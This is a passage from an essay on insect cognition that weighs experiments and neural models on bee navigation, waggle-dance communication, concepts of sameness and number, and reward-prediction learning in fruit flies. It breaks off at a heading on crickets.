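An experimenter could distinguish the three models by controlling both what bees see and what they use as a compass. The experiment could take place in a large flight hall with a lamp for a sun, laid out like the earlier example on a smaller scale. Bees would learn where the clover and the pond are only on separate trips from the hive, and screens would ensure that no landmark is visible from both. The experimenter would then make a bee at the clover short of water and open a direct route to the pond, which would remain hidden from view.

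- A bee that can only match views would have nothing to match on the new route. It would search, or go back by way of the hive.
- A bee with stored vectors or a full map would set off north-west.

In a second test, the experimenter moves the lamp 90 degrees clockwise around the hall just before the bee leaves, but doesn't move the landmarks around the clover. The bee should now fly north-east if it steers by lamp-based vectors, but still north-west if it reads its direction from the terrain, as Cheeseman's team thinks bees do. Menzel would probably object that tests in a hall can't show how bees navigate over hundreds of metres. The first test would therefore be worth repeating outdoors with radar, at sites where image analysis had shown that view-matching would fail.

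### Whether belief needs a map

Someone new to a town may know the distance and direction from home to each shop without having an overall picture of the town. They still have beliefs about where the shops are. They can set out for the bakery when they want bread and stay home when they don't, and with some effort they could work out how to get from the bakery to the bank. A bee that could do the same with stored vectors would pass the test of shared use, even if Wehner were right that it had no map. A full map would matter more for recombination, since it would let the bee relate many more places to one another.

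The most useful experiment on belief may therefore be to move one of the places. Suppose the pond moves 100 m east, and the bee learns this only on trips from the hive. If the bee uses one record of the pond for all its trips, its shortcut from the clover should change from (−200, 200) to (−100, 200) on the first attempt, although it has never flown from the clover to the pond's new site. If it relies on a separate habit for each trip, it should go to the old site. Desert ants have already shown a similar effect, in which a change in their way home also shifted their next trip out to the food, but that involved a single food site, and a general shift in the ants' compass could explain it. In the pond test, the experimenter could check for such a shift by seeing whether the bee still flew correctly from the hive to the clover.

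## What the waggle dance tells its followers

A bee can also learn where food is without having been there, by following another bee's waggle dance. It may get only a flying instruction from the dance, or it may relate the message to its own memory of the landscape, as a person does on hearing that a bakery has opened behind the station. The second would be much better evidence of belief, because the bee would have to combine information from two sources.

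### How to read a dance

A returning forager runs forward across the dark comb while waggling its abdomen, circles back, waggles forward again and circles back on the other side. The angle of the waggle run from vertical gives the food's direction relative to the sun, and a longer run means the food is farther away.

Suppose a run points 40 degrees to the right of vertical and lasts 0.86 seconds. At midday in the northern hemisphere the sun is due south, so the food lies 40 degrees west of south. For the distance, Luebbert and Pachter (2024), in *The miscalibration of the honeybee odometer*, cite a calibration by Schürch and colleagues in which a run lasts 0.17 seconds plus 1.38 seconds for every kilometre. The food is therefore

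(0.86 − 0.17) / 1.38 = 0.5 km away.

Later, when the sun has moved 30 degrees west, a dance for the same food points only 10 degrees to the right.

Followers can't see the dance, but the dancer's body pushes their antennae about. Anna Hadjitofi and Barbara Webb have proposed a circuit that computes the direction the dance indicates from the position of the follower's antennae and the follower's orientation to gravity. In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues filmed six followers and ran their antennal positions through a simulation of this circuit. The bees' later flights agreed better with the simulated directions than with the angles of the dancers' runs, though six bees is a small sample.

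The dance indicates how far away the food is and in which direction, but not what it is. To arrive at "nectar, half a kilometre away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun", the follower has to combine the dancer's movement with a taste of what she has brought back.

### Description and instruction

Millikan thinks the dance both describes where the nectar is and directs other bees to go there. She may be right about the dance, but that doesn't mean the follower's resulting state does both. If the dance acted on followers directly, as Millikan supposes a hen's food call acts on her chicks, they would go where it pointed. But experienced foragers often follow a dance and then fly to a site they already know, so a follower seems able to take in the information without obeying the instruction.

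There is less evidence that followers judge whether a dance is true. *Honey bees increase recruitment effort* (2026) reports that "honest" dancers put more effort into recruiting. According to British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Honeybees Adjust Their Dances Based on Information Reliability*, dancers did this when their directions were accurate and verified, but "liar" and "unverified" dancers did not. The followers behaved the same way in every condition.

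### The boat on the lake

The best-known evidence that followers judge dances comes from James Gould and Carol Gould. As Carruthers describes the experiment, they trained one group of bees to fly to a boat on a lake and another to fly to a spot on the shore. Both places were equally far from the hive and offered a weak sugar solution. When the Goulds made both solutions much stronger, both groups danced. Plenty of recruits flew to the shore, but none flew to the boat. As the boat moved closer to the far shore, more recruits came to it. Carruthers mentions the suggestion that bees compare a dance with a mental map and reject food in the middle of a lake.

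He also cites a later experiment as establishing the same result. For *Honeybee Odometry* (2004), Tautz, Zhang and colleagues moved a feeder over 190 m of land, then by boat over 240 m of water, and finally across an island. The trained bees followed it the whole way and kept dancing vigorously, but very few recruits appeared while the feeder was on the water. Recruits appeared again at the island, where some were searching the shore shortly before the boat arrived.

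Tautz and colleagues treat the mental map as only one of four possible explanations. Recruits might have flown at a different height from the dancers and so misjudged the distance, or they might have lacked the help that experienced foragers sometimes give at a feeder. The dances might also have been too imprecise, because bees measure distance by the visual movement they see in flight, and they see little of it over water. Over the first stretch of land, each extra metre added about 1.97 milliseconds to the waggle run, but over water it added only 0.55. An error of 50 milliseconds would put a recruit about 25 m off over land and about 92 m off over water. Tautz and colleagues think imprecision is an unlikely explanation because the boat was large and the only object on the lake.

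(Luebbert and Pachter include this experiment in a list of bee studies whose measurements fit a straight line suspiciously well. *Miscalibration of simulations* (2024) replies that their simulations confuse the variation among single waggle runs with the variation among averages. The dispute doesn't concern the number of recruits at the boat.)

*Honeybees do not reject dances for 'implausible' locations* (Wray, Klein and colleagues, 2008) contradicts the Goulds' conclusion. Even without that study, a shortage of bees at a boat would be weak evidence of rejection, because recruits may have accepted the dance, set out and failed to find the boat. The bees that searched the island's shore before the boat landed were evidently willing to cross the lake. The claim that bees find some dances implausible is unsupported unless someone tracks followers from the hive and shows that they stay there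 because of where the dance points.

### Recruits released in the wrong place

Moving a recruit before it sets out is a better way to test whether it uses its own knowledge. Suppose the food is 400 m north of the hive, and an experimenter releases the recruit 300 m east of the hive. If the bee simply carries out an instruction, it will fly 400 m north and end up 300 m east of the food. If it has worked out where the food is and recognises the release site, it can fly 500 m north-west, straight to the food.

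In *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that displaced recruits drifted towards the true site. They concluded that recruits use the dance as more than an instruction.

The same group then asked whether recruits also expect the landscape the dancer flew over. In *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025) trained a few bees to a feeder 431 m from the hive, along a gravel road running roughly north. The recruits had explored the area but had never visited the feeder. Once a recruit had followed a dance, the researchers caught it and released it at the hive, on a similar road elsewhere, or on level grassland 185 m from the second release site.

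| Release site | Flew a danced vector | Where they then searched |
|---|---|---|
| Hive | 21 of 21 | Around the feeder's location |
| Similar road | 19 of 24 | Mostly along that road, and some along a parallel one |
| Grassland | 12 of 21 | Mostly near the release site |

The first set of results is weaker than it looks, because the grassland bees differed significantly from the bees released at the hive but not from those released on the similar road, and the second comparison matters most. The searches are better evidence. Bees released on the similar road searched along a stretch about as long as the one the dancers had flown, and their searches were significantly straighter than those of the grassland bees. No recruit landed at the feeder, which had no scent or colour mark.

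Wang and colleagues reanalysed data from earlier experiments to rule out the possibility that bees simply like following roads. Recruits from a colony 4.4 km away did not follow the road when released at the same roadside site. However, these bees did not fly the danced vector either, apparently because they recognised that they were in the wrong place. Their behaviour therefore can't show what a bee would do if it were already flying north and came across a road running the same way.

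In another control, the dancers had reached their feeder by flying over grass. When released at one site, their recruits did not follow a north-south road, but the dance had directed them 69 degrees east of north, so the road was little use to them. When released at the roadside site used in the main experiment, recruits to this feeder searched partly along the road, although their dancers had not followed one. They may have been trying to reach the feeder, which was beside that road, or the road itself may have attracted them.

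On a simpler reading, a bee flying by a danced vector will follow any road that runs in roughly the right direction, whether or not it expected one. The roadside may also have looked more like the area around the hive, which would have made the bees more willing to carry on. To test the claim about expectation, the researchers could train dancers to fly over grass to a feeder in the same direction as before, and release the recruits on the road. If the recruits followed the road as much as before, the dancers' route would have made no difference.

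### A detour on the way to the food

Landmarks make it hard to tell how much a bee gets from the danced vector alone. Hadjitofi and colleagues first trained foragers to a feeder at the end of a 12.4 m tunnel. They then caught foragers and new recruits leaving the hive and made them fly through a different tunnel, 2 m long, that usually pointed to one side of the food. They tried to remove the influence of landmarks by filming the bees for less than a second after they left this second tunnel.

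As the bees came out of the tunnel, they turned towards where the food should have been. Both foragers and recruits headed in the correct direction on average, but individual bees were widely scattered, and some recruits were more than 90 degrees off. Bees whose tunnel pointed straight at the food continued in that direction on average, so the turns weren't just a tendency to circle after leaving a tunnel.

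Egelhaaf and Lindemann think it is an open question whether flying bees compare a danced vector with their own path integration, and this result partly answers it. A bee that made the comparison would allow for the detour and turn towards the food when it left the tunnel, but a bee that had stored only a compass direction would turn by almost the same angle. If the training direction is east and the detour runs 45 degrees to the left of it, the bee emerges 1.4 m east and 1.4 m north of where it started. The food is then 11.0 m to the east and 1.4 m to the south, or about 7 degrees south of east. The bee should turn 52 degrees to head for the food and 45 degrees to resume the compass direction. The flights were too widely scattered for the experiment to distinguish the two.

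Some foragers flew several different detours, and their paths seemed to converge on one place, which suggests they were heading for a location. Hadjitofi and colleagues say they would need more examples to establish this. A 6 m detour at the same angle would separate the two predictions by about 27 degrees, if bees would fly it. They often refused detours of 60 degrees or more.

### When landmarks change the distance

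The distance a bee signals in its dance doesn't always directly reflect how much the scene moved during its flight. In a narrow tunnel with patterned walls, the scene moves past so quickly that bees usually dance as if they had flown much farther. Menzel and Galizia (2024), in *Landmark knowledge overrides optic flow in honeybee waggle dance distance estimation*, tested whether this still happens when bees know the area around the tunnel and can see some of it through the mesh roof.

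| Bees' experience and route | Average waggles per run | Distance indicated |
|---|---|---|
| New to the area, 6 m tunnel at the hive | 4.1 | 262 m |
| Knew the area, 6 m tunnel at the hive | None | Close to the hive |
| Knew the area, 321 m in the open | 5.1 | 321 m |
| Knew the area, 321 m and then the tunnel | 4.2 | 265 m |
| Same route, with screens hiding the landmarks | 7.6 | 481 m |

The scale of about 63 m per waggle comes from the 321 m flight in the open. The bees that made no waggles performed round dances, which bees use for nearby food.

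The most important comparison is between the first two rows. Both groups flew through a 6 m tunnel at the hive, but only the bees that didn't know the area treated it as a long flight. The two groups came from different colonies, which weakens the comparison, but the screens had a similar effect on a single colony. The result for bees new to the area agrees fairly well with earlier tunnel experiments. That agreement is useful because Luebbert and Pachter found duplicated figures and inconsistencies in several classic papers on how bees measure distance, and called for researchers to repeat the experiments.

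A bee that flies 6 m and then dances for food 262 m away is sending a clearly false message. The dances of bees that knew the area are more interesting for the question of belief, because these bees seem to have corrected one source of information with another. Starzak and Newen count this kind of correction as a mark of belief. It doesn't require a map, though. Menzel and Galizia favour a map, but they accept that bees might instead store a separate home vector for each familiar place.

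### How precise the message is

In *The “Language” of Honeybees* (2025), Jürgen Tautz argues that the dance only sends recruits to a broad area, rather than giving the food's coordinates as textbooks often say. The recruits then search the area and find the food by its scent or by signals from other bees. Dancers also fly noisily around the food and release an attractive scent there. Tautz points out that a recruit's first trip can take up to 50 times as long as the dancer's, which is hard to explain if the recruit knows exactly where to go.

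The dances vary a great deal. Nearly all the dancers that Hadjitofi and colleagues studied pointed more than 60 degrees away from the food in at least one or two runs. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Track Bees in 3D and Discover Remarkable Secret Navigation Skills* gives a deviation of about 30 degrees for food about 100 m away, which would put a recruit about 52 m from it. *Imprecision in waggle dances of the honeybee (Apis mellifera)* (Weidenmüller and Seeley, 1999) discusses the hypothesis that some of this imprecision may be useful because it spreads recruits over a patch of flowers. On that view, the dance indicates an area, so a recruit that lands some way from the dancer's own flower hasn't been misled.

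However, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Encoding and decoding of the information in the honeybee waggle dance*, found that recruits searched more precisely than the scatter of the dances would predict. They suggest that recruits average several runs and use their memory of the landscape. If errors in single runs are independent and typically about 30 degrees, averaging nine runs would reduce the error to about 10 degrees. That would make the dance a better guide than Tautz's examples suggest, though a recruit might still need scent to find a small feeder.

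The University of Freiburg reports that individual bees fly to familiar places far more accurately than their dances indicate. These bees could use landmarks along the route. The foragers that came out of Hadjitofi's tunnels had almost no time to use any, and they scattered nearly as widely as the recruits. So a forager's precision probably depends largely on landmarks, which the dance can't convey. A recruit could fill in that information only from its own memory of the area.

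## Whether bees learn abstract concepts

The foragers that waited for a dance about their old site seem to have recognised that two locations were the same. They could have done this without a general idea of sameness that also applies to colours, smells or anything else. Some biologists think bees do have such an idea and a sense of number, which would weaken the objection that insects lack the concepts needed for belief. But very small simulated circuits can reproduce much of what the bees do.

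### Same and different

*Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) describes how Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees in 2001 to fly into a Y-shaped maze for sugar water. At the entrance, the bee passed a sample, such as a blue disc. It then chose between two arms, one marked blue and the other yellow, and found sugar only behind the colour that matched the sample. The researchers varied the sample and the arm that held the sugar, so a bee could not succeed by always choosing blue or always turning left.

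After 60 trials, the researchers replaced the colours with black-and-white gratings that the bees had never seen in the maze. The bees chose the grating that matched the sample. Bees trained on gratings or smells could also match colours. Other bees learned to choose whatever differed from the sample, and they too applied the rule to new patterns. On average, the bees chose correctly about 75 per cent of the time with both familiar and new stimuli, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They got no reward for the new stimuli, so they can't have learned the answers during the test.

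One objection is that foraging bees tend to keep visiting the same kind of flower, so they may prefer whatever they saw last. Giurfa replies that this habit depends on finding food at the flower, and the bees found none at the sample. The habit also wouldn't explain how bees learn to choose the stimulus that differs from the sample.

Weise, Ortiz and Tibbetts (2022), in *Paper wasps form abstract concept of ‘same and different’*, used pairs of stimuli instead of a sample. Some wasps received a mild electric shock with pairs of different colours but not with pairs of identical colours, and for others it was the reverse. After four rounds of training, the wasps chose the safe kind of pair in about 8 of 10 trials with new colours, and did as well with pictures of wasp faces or with smells.

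The smell test is weaker evidence than it sounds. A "same" pair of smells was a single compound and a "different" pair was a blend of two, so the wasp never had two separate smells to compare. It might have learned to prefer uniform things to mixed ones, a rule that would also work for colours and faces. Uniformity is an abstract property, but a wasp could detect it without comparing two separate objects.

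(Not every arthropod passes such tests. *Exploring Higher-Order Conceptual Learning in an Arthropod* reports that whip spiders, relatives of true spiders, did not transfer either rule to new stimuli, though the design may have been at fault.)

### Numbers up to about four

Marie Dacke and Mandyam Srinivasan, who also ran the tunnel experiments on distance, found that bees could locate food, apparently by counting the landmarks they passed on the way (Agrillo 2012, *Once upon a time there was complex numerical estimation*).

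In *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, Gross, Pahl and colleagues (2009) applied the matching rule to number. A bee saw two or three items at the entrance and had to choose the display with the same number. The bees learned this and could then tell three from four without more training, but failed at four versus five, four versus six and five versus six.

Scarlett Howard and colleagues trained some bees to choose the display with fewer shapes and others to choose the one with more. Bees that had learned to choose fewer then tended to prefer a blank display to one with shapes, which the team took as evidence that the bees placed zero at the bottom of a series of numbers. In another experiment, the colour of a sample display indicated whether the bee should choose a display with one more shape than the sample or one fewer. The team described this as addition and subtraction.

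*Quantitative abilities of invertebrates*, a review of methods, reports that Samuel Shaki and Martin Fischer criticized these experiments. They thought the tests with new displays were not demanding enough, and wanted the arithmetic study to compare problems with the same answer, such as 4 − 1 and 2 + 1. Howard's team replied that it had used thousands of patterns and controlled for visual features such as the total area of the shapes.

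### Number or edges

A display with more shapes usually has more of other visual features too. MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, measured the displays from the zero experiment. The total area of black was constant, but the total length of the edges was strongly correlated with the number of shapes (0.93), as was spatial frequency, roughly how often light and dark alternate across the display (0.92). The convex hull, the smallest outline without dents that encloses all the shapes, was less strongly correlated with number (0.44).

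They then trained 20 bees on these displays, half to choose more shapes and half to choose fewer. With a new shape, the bees chose correctly 71 per cent of the time. When two displays had the same number of shapes but differed in the other features, about two thirds of choices followed those features. In the most damaging test, number favoured one display and the other features favoured the other. Bees rewarded for choosing more shapes tended to choose two shapes with long edges over three with shorter ones. Across both groups, only 37 per cent of choices were correct by number.

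A simulation with nine neurons, seven of which respond to spatial frequency, also reproduced the earlier results, including the response to zero. A blank sheet has no edges and no alternation of light and dark, so it comes at the bottom of the scale.

Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues, including Howard and Giurfa, replied in *Stimuli that fit* (2026) that the earlier analysis had left out the low spatial frequencies on which bees' vision depends. After recalculating with the range of frequencies a bee can see, they concluded that the bees were responding to number, not spatial frequency.

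This is a good answer to the claim about spatial frequency, and it weakens the nine-neuron model in its published form. But it can't by itself explain why MaBouDi's bees preferred two shapes to three after they had been rewarded with sugar for choosing more. They could also have used edge length or convex hull to choose the display with two. The paper also goes too far when it describes the bees as engaged in "abstract numerical reasoning", a phrase that Popular Science quotes in *Honeybees understand basic math*. Ruling out spatial frequency would at most show that bees are sensitive to number, and an animal can be sensitive to number without reasoning about it.

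Bumblebees may differ from honeybees here. In an earlier experiment by MaBouDi and colleagues, bumblebees trained on number saw ten displays at once. The bees did not favour longer edges when two displays had the same number of shapes. Even so, the researchers think the bees could have relied on how long it took to inspect all the shapes.

### How a simulated bee learns sameness

Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*, simulated a mushroom body that learns both of Giurfa's rules. They started from the finding that Kenyon cells, the most numerous neurons in the mushroom body, respond up to 50 per cent less to something the bee has just met. The model works as follows:

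1. The bee passes the sample, and the Kenyon cells that respond to it become less responsive. When the bee meets the same stimulus in the maze, they respond at 0.7 of their original strength.
2. A few inhibitory neurons add up the activity of all the Kenyon cells. Their threshold is high, so they fire at a new stimulus and stay silent at a repeated one.
3. When the inhibitory neurons fire, they hold back the neurons that make the bee enter an arm. If the bee enters anyway and finds sugar, this inhibition weakens. If it finds nothing, the inhibition strengthens.

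Suppose a new stimulus has a pull of 1 on the bee and a repeated one has a pull of 0.7. Under the matching rule, the bee finds no sugar when it enters the arm with the new stimulus, so the inhibition grows. Once the inhibition reaches 0.8, the new stimulus has a net pull of only 0.2, and the bee prefers the repeated one. Under the opposite rule, the inhibition shrinks. Once it falls to 0.1, the new stimulus has a net pull of 0.9, and the bee prefers it.

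The inhibitory neurons respond to total activity, whichever Kenyon cells produce it, so a rule learned with colours also works for gratings and smells. The simulated bees learned at about the same rate as real ones. When Cope and colleagues stopped the inhibitory connections from changing, the rule no longer transferred to new stimuli.

The model makes several predictions that we would not expect merely from the idea that bees have a concept of sameness:

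- Blocking change at these inhibitory connections should abolish same-different learning but leave a bee able to learn that a particular smell means sugar.
- Bees should learn to choose the match faster than they learn to choose the non-match.
- Bees should start with a slight bias towards the non-matching stimulus, because they found sugar behind an unfamiliar stimulus while getting used to the maze. Cope and colleagues see signs of this in the 2001 data, but Giurfa says the learning curves for some of these tasks show no early bias.
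- Strong stimuli should confuse the bee, if Kenyon cells respond more to them. A repeated stimulus 1.5 times as strong as the sample would produce a response of 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, and the bee would treat it as new.

The timing is a problem for the model. The drop in the Kenyon cells' response lasts for several minutes, but Giurfa reports that a bee remembers the sample for only about five seconds. If the drop were the bee's only memory of the sample, we would expect the bee to remember it for much longer.

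The published model also seems unable to reproduce the results of an experiment that predates it. Zhang (2006), in *Learning of Abstract Concepts and Rules by the Honeybee*, describes bees that flew past two patterns in a tunnel and then had to choose the one they had seen first. They were right 73 per cent of the time, and about 65 per cent of the time with new patterns. Other bees learned to choose the second pattern. Both patterns are repeats by the time the bee chooses, so the published model would reduce its response to both by the same amount and have no basis for choosing. A version in which the response recovers gradually might do better, since the cells would have had slightly longer to recover from the first pattern.

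### Counting with four neurons

Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, showed how much a bee's way of flying can simplify counting. Bees inspect a display from one or two centimetres away and pass over the shapes one at a time. MaBouDi, Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns*, report that bumblebees scan this way in number tasks. Bees also seem to have trouble taking in a complicated picture at a glance. Perry and colleagues describe bumblebees that could find a diagonal yellow bar when it appeared for only 25 milliseconds, but needed longer to tell a circle from a spider shape.

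In the simulation, one neuron responds whenever the view changes between light and dark. It strongly excites a second neuron, which signals that a change has just happened, and weakly excites a third, whose activity builds up with each change. A fourth subtracts the third's activity from the second's, so its own activity falls as the bee passes over more shapes. A bee looking for fewer shapes lands if this activity is still high at the end of the scan, and a bee looking for more lands if it is low.

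With this rule, the simulated bee ranks a blank sheet below any number of shapes and, like real bees, does better when two numbers are further apart. It outperforms real bees, which failed to choose zero over two. However, Vasas and Chittka assumed an ideal flight path for the zero task, because Howard's team had not recorded the real ones. They also set the connection strengths by hand, as *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron* points out, so their model doesn't explain how a bee would learn the task.

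Vasas and Chittka predict that bees will underestimate the number if they are interrupted during the scan, because the running total fades, and will do worse if they have to view the display from further away. They also expect the counter to be colour-blind. A bee with a concept of number might have the same difficulties if it forgot quickly or saw poorly. Their prediction about choosing the middle number of three is more useful. The circuit scores each display separately and can favour high or low scores, so a bee that relies on it should be unable to learn this task, whereas a bee that understood the numbers as a series might manage it.

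The matching experiment by Gross and colleagues suggests that bees need more than this circuit. After seeing three items, a bee had to choose three over two in one test and three over four in another. A fixed preference for high or low scores would not produce both choices. The bee would have to store the sample's score and compare it with the scores of the two displays, unless it could find the match by some other feature, such as edge length.

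### Explaining a concept or explaining it away

Researchers draw different conclusions from these models. Vasas and Chittka say their network solves its tasks without any concept or "understanding". Giurfa thinks bees meet the criteria that biologists use for concepts in vertebrates, and welcomes Cope's model as a clue to how a small brain could have them. Cope and colleagues question whether learning an abstract concept is a higher mental process, since it may need little more machinery than simple association.

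There is no need to credit an animal with a concept if a simple mechanism explains its behavior and the animal never uses the relation that the concept describes. Bees can learn to choose a pattern in which one item is above another, but they may not need a concept of "above" to do so. *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task* suggests that they inspect only the bottom of the pattern. If they find the familiar reference item there, the other item must be above it, so they can choose correctly without comparing the positions of the two items.

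Cope's model, by contrast, responds to a relation. Its inhibitory neurons fire when a stimulus differs from what the bee has just seen, whatever the two stimuli are. It seems reasonable to say that these neurons represent novelty. But a person who understands sameness can also notice that two familiar things are the same, or that two pairs are alike because each contains a mismatch. The published model can do neither, and the generality constraint would require still more.

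### Tasks that are too hard for the small circuits

An experimenter could find out whether bees have more than a novelty detector by making the correct rule change from trial to trial. The bee would pass a pair of patterns at the entrance. If they matched, sugar would be behind another matching pair, and if they differed, it would be behind another mismatched pair. Cope's model learns to favour either novelty or repetition by slowly adjusting its connections, so it could not switch rules on each trial. The paper wasps did not have to switch, because each wasp learned only one rule. After training the bees with colours, the experimenter would test them with gratings, and then with smells from two separate sources, which the bees would have to compare.

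The best new stimuli for testing number would come from another sense. Bees that had learned to match two or three shapes could instead receive two or three puffs of scent at the entrance, with the total amount of scent and time held constant. Puffs of scent have no edges or spatial frequency and would not activate a counter that responds to changes in brightness. MaBouDi and colleagues recommend this kind of test and mention monkeys that could match a mixed series of shapes and tones to a display with the same total number of squares.

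The experimenter should also give the bee a new use for what it has learned. Zhang reports that bees can learn to turn left after seeing blue and right after seeing yellow, so they might learn to turn according to whether two patterns match. Suppose a matching pair means that sugar water is on the left and plain water is on the right, and a mismatched pair means the reverse. During training, the bee would sample both liquids, but only while collecting sugar. The experimenter would then heat the hive until the colony needed water, and show the bee a new matching pair. A bee that had only learned to turn left after a match would go to the sugar water. If the bee turned right on its first attempt, it would be using the match as information about where both liquids were, and choosing its goal according to its current need.

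## Whether insects want things

If a bee turned right because its overheated colony needed water, it would have to want water, or at least be in a state that had the same function. But "want" covers several kinds of state, and an insect could have one without the others.

- A *drive* is a bodily need, such as hunger, that changes what an animal does. It need not be directed at anything in particular. A starving nematode moves about more, but at random.
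- A *learned value* is a record of how good or bad a cue has turned out to be. A fly that smelled something while it ate sugar may approach the smell later just because the smell now counts as good, with no record that the good thing was sugar.
- A *represented outcome* is a result that the animal pursues because it expects that result and currently values it. A fly that approached the smell in order to get sugar would lose interest if sugar began to make it ill.

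Someone who walks into a bakery may be hungry, like the smell and want a bun, all at once. Only wanting the bun resembles the desire in Carruthers' example, where someone wants the plants to have water and acts on what they believe about the rain. (The goal angle that steers a walking fly is different again, since it only sets which way the fly should face.)

### Telling an outcome from a learned value

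The revaluation test can show whether an animal represents the outcome a signal predicts or has only learned a value for the signal. Mizunami (2021), in *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?*, describes a version for rats that have learned that a sound means food. With the sound off, experimenters feed the rats that food until they are full, or make them ill after they eat it, and then play the sound without food. If the rats respond less than before, the sound must have made them expect food, because nothing has changed the value of the sound itself. If they respond as much as before, the sound probably triggers the response directly. Mammals show both patterns, depending on the task.

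But a full stomach also reduces hunger, which might weaken every learned response the animal has. Experimenters can solve this problem by using two rewards, as psychologists did with the lever and the chain. Suppose an insect that is both hungry and thirsty learns that one smell means water and another means sugar. It then drinks as much water as it likes, away from both smells, and later meets each smell again without a reward.

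| What guides the insect | Response to the water smell | Response to the sugar smell |
|---|---|---|
| A general drive, which drinking reduces | Weaker | Weaker |
| A learned value | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A represented outcome | Weaker | Unchanged |

An experimenter who used only the water smell couldn't tell whether the behavior came from a general drive or from a representation of the outcome. Most experiments on insects have used only one smell.

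### How a fly learns that a smell is good

Learned value is the best understood of the three, because researchers have traced much of the circuit for it in the fly's mushroom body. Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny (2021), in *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors*, base their model on the following sequence:

1. A smell activates a small share of the Kenyon cells. In one of their simulations it activates 5 per cent of 2,000.
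2. The active Kenyon cells excite two sets of output neurons. One set makes the fly more likely to approach, and the other makes it more likely to keep away.
3. If sugar arrives with the smell, a group of dopamine neurons weakens the connections from the active Kenyon cells to the avoidance outputs. If an electric shock arrives, a different group weakens the connections to the approach outputs.
4. When the smell returns, the balance between the outputs has shifted.

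Suppose a new smell drives a fly's approach and avoidance outputs at a strength of 10 each, so the fly has no preference. After the fly gets sugar along with the smell, the smell still drives the approach outputs at 10 but the avoidance outputs at only 6. The difference of 4 is the smell's learned value. The fly has come to like the smell because its avoidance outputs now respond less. The value of 4 doesn't show whether the reward was sugar, water or something else.

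### Learning from surprise

Bennett and colleagues propose that flies learn from the difference between the reward they get and the reward they expected. The simplest version of the rule is

change in value = learning rate × (reward − expected reward).

With a learning rate of 0.5 and a reward of 1, three trials go like this:

| Trial | Expected reward | Error | Change in value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
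| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The fly learns less from the same drop of sugar each time. If no sugar came on a fourth trial, the value would fall to about 0.44. A fly that learned from the reward alone would add 0.5 to the value on every rewarded trial and learn nothing when the reward was missing.

Insects' learning levels off. *A Mechanistic Model for Reward Prediction and Extinction Learning* mentions this for honeybees and reproduces it in a simulated fly. But levelling off is weak evidence for the rule, since a connection that has weakened to zero can't weaken any further.

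Choices between uncertain rewards are more revealing. In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023) put single flies in a Y-shaped arena with clean air in one arm and a different smell in each of the other two. When a fly reached the end of a scented arm, a pulse of light could activate its sugar-sensing neurons, which rewarded the fly without filling it up. Each smell had its own chance of making a reward available, and the reward then stayed available until the fly collected it. The researchers changed these chances after every 80 choices.

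The 18 flies roughly followed the matching law, under which an animal divides its choices in proportion to the rewards it gets. For example, a fly that gets 30 rewards from one smell and 10 from the other should choose the first smell 60 times out of 80. Each smell then yields half a reward per choice. The flies' preferences were slightly weaker than the law predicts.

A simple habit of staying after a reward and switching after a failure didn't explain the flies' choices. Earlier rewards also mattered, and their influence faded over about seven trials on average, which corresponds to a learning rate of roughly 0.13. At this rate, a smell's value would cover 88 per cent of the distance to its new level in 15 trials and 94 per cent in 20. This agrees well with the 15 to 20 trials the flies took to settle after the chances of reward changed.

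Rajagopalan and colleagues then activated the reward-related dopamine neurons directly, so that every reward sent the same signal however much the fly expected it. If rewards can only weaken connections, the connections for two rewarded smells should both end up weak, and the fly should choose about equally between them. The simulation predicted no preference when one smell was rewarded 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and a preference that levelled off at about 75 per cent when only one smell was rewarded. Real flies came close to both predictions, and another 26 flies showed much less matching when the reward probabilities changed from block to block.

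There is good behavioural evidence that flies compare rewards with expectations, although a rule without expectations fitted some individual flies better. Recordings from dopamine neurons are less clear. Bennett and colleagues know of only one study, by Dylla and colleagues, that followed these neurons through repeated pairings of a smell with a reinforcer. The neurons' responses shrank over time, as they should if flies compare rewards with expectations, but they shrank about as much when 90 seconds separated the smell from the reinforcer.

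Another difficulty is blocking. If an animal already expects sugar from smell X, and then gets the same sugar with X and Y together, the rule implies it should learn little about Y. Mizunami reports that crickets show this effect, but many experiments on insects have found only partial blocking. Bennett and colleagues think a mixture may activate a different set of Kenyon cells than its parts do. If only 60 per cent of the cells that learned about X respond to the mixture, the fly expects a reward of 0.6 instead of 1, and it can learn about Y from the surprise of the remaining 0.4.

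They tested two versions of their model against 439 behavioural experiments, many of which silenced or activated particular neurons. The effects of these interventions correlated with the models' predictions at 0.68 and 0.65. The two versions have different wiring but fit the results about equally well, so behaviour of this kind can't yet show which is right. Zhao, Widmer and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive olfactory learning in Drosophila*, offer an alternative in which dopamine signals the level the prediction should reach, not the error. Webb (2024), in *Beyond prediction error*, regards the learning rule as an open question and suspects the mushroom body can do more than reduce errors.

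Whichever rule is right, an expected reward is a learned value. It resembles a belief as much as a desire, since it is an estimate of how much reward has followed a smell and can be out of date. The dopamine signal can teach a fly to approach something without being attractive while it lasts, so it is not a feeling of wanting that gets attached to the smell. In *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons*, Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues (2025) activated the whole population of reward-related dopamine neurons and found that flies immediately showed aversion, both in their feeding and in where they chose to be, but were later attracted to a cue that had accompanied the activation.

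### Crickets that have drunk enough

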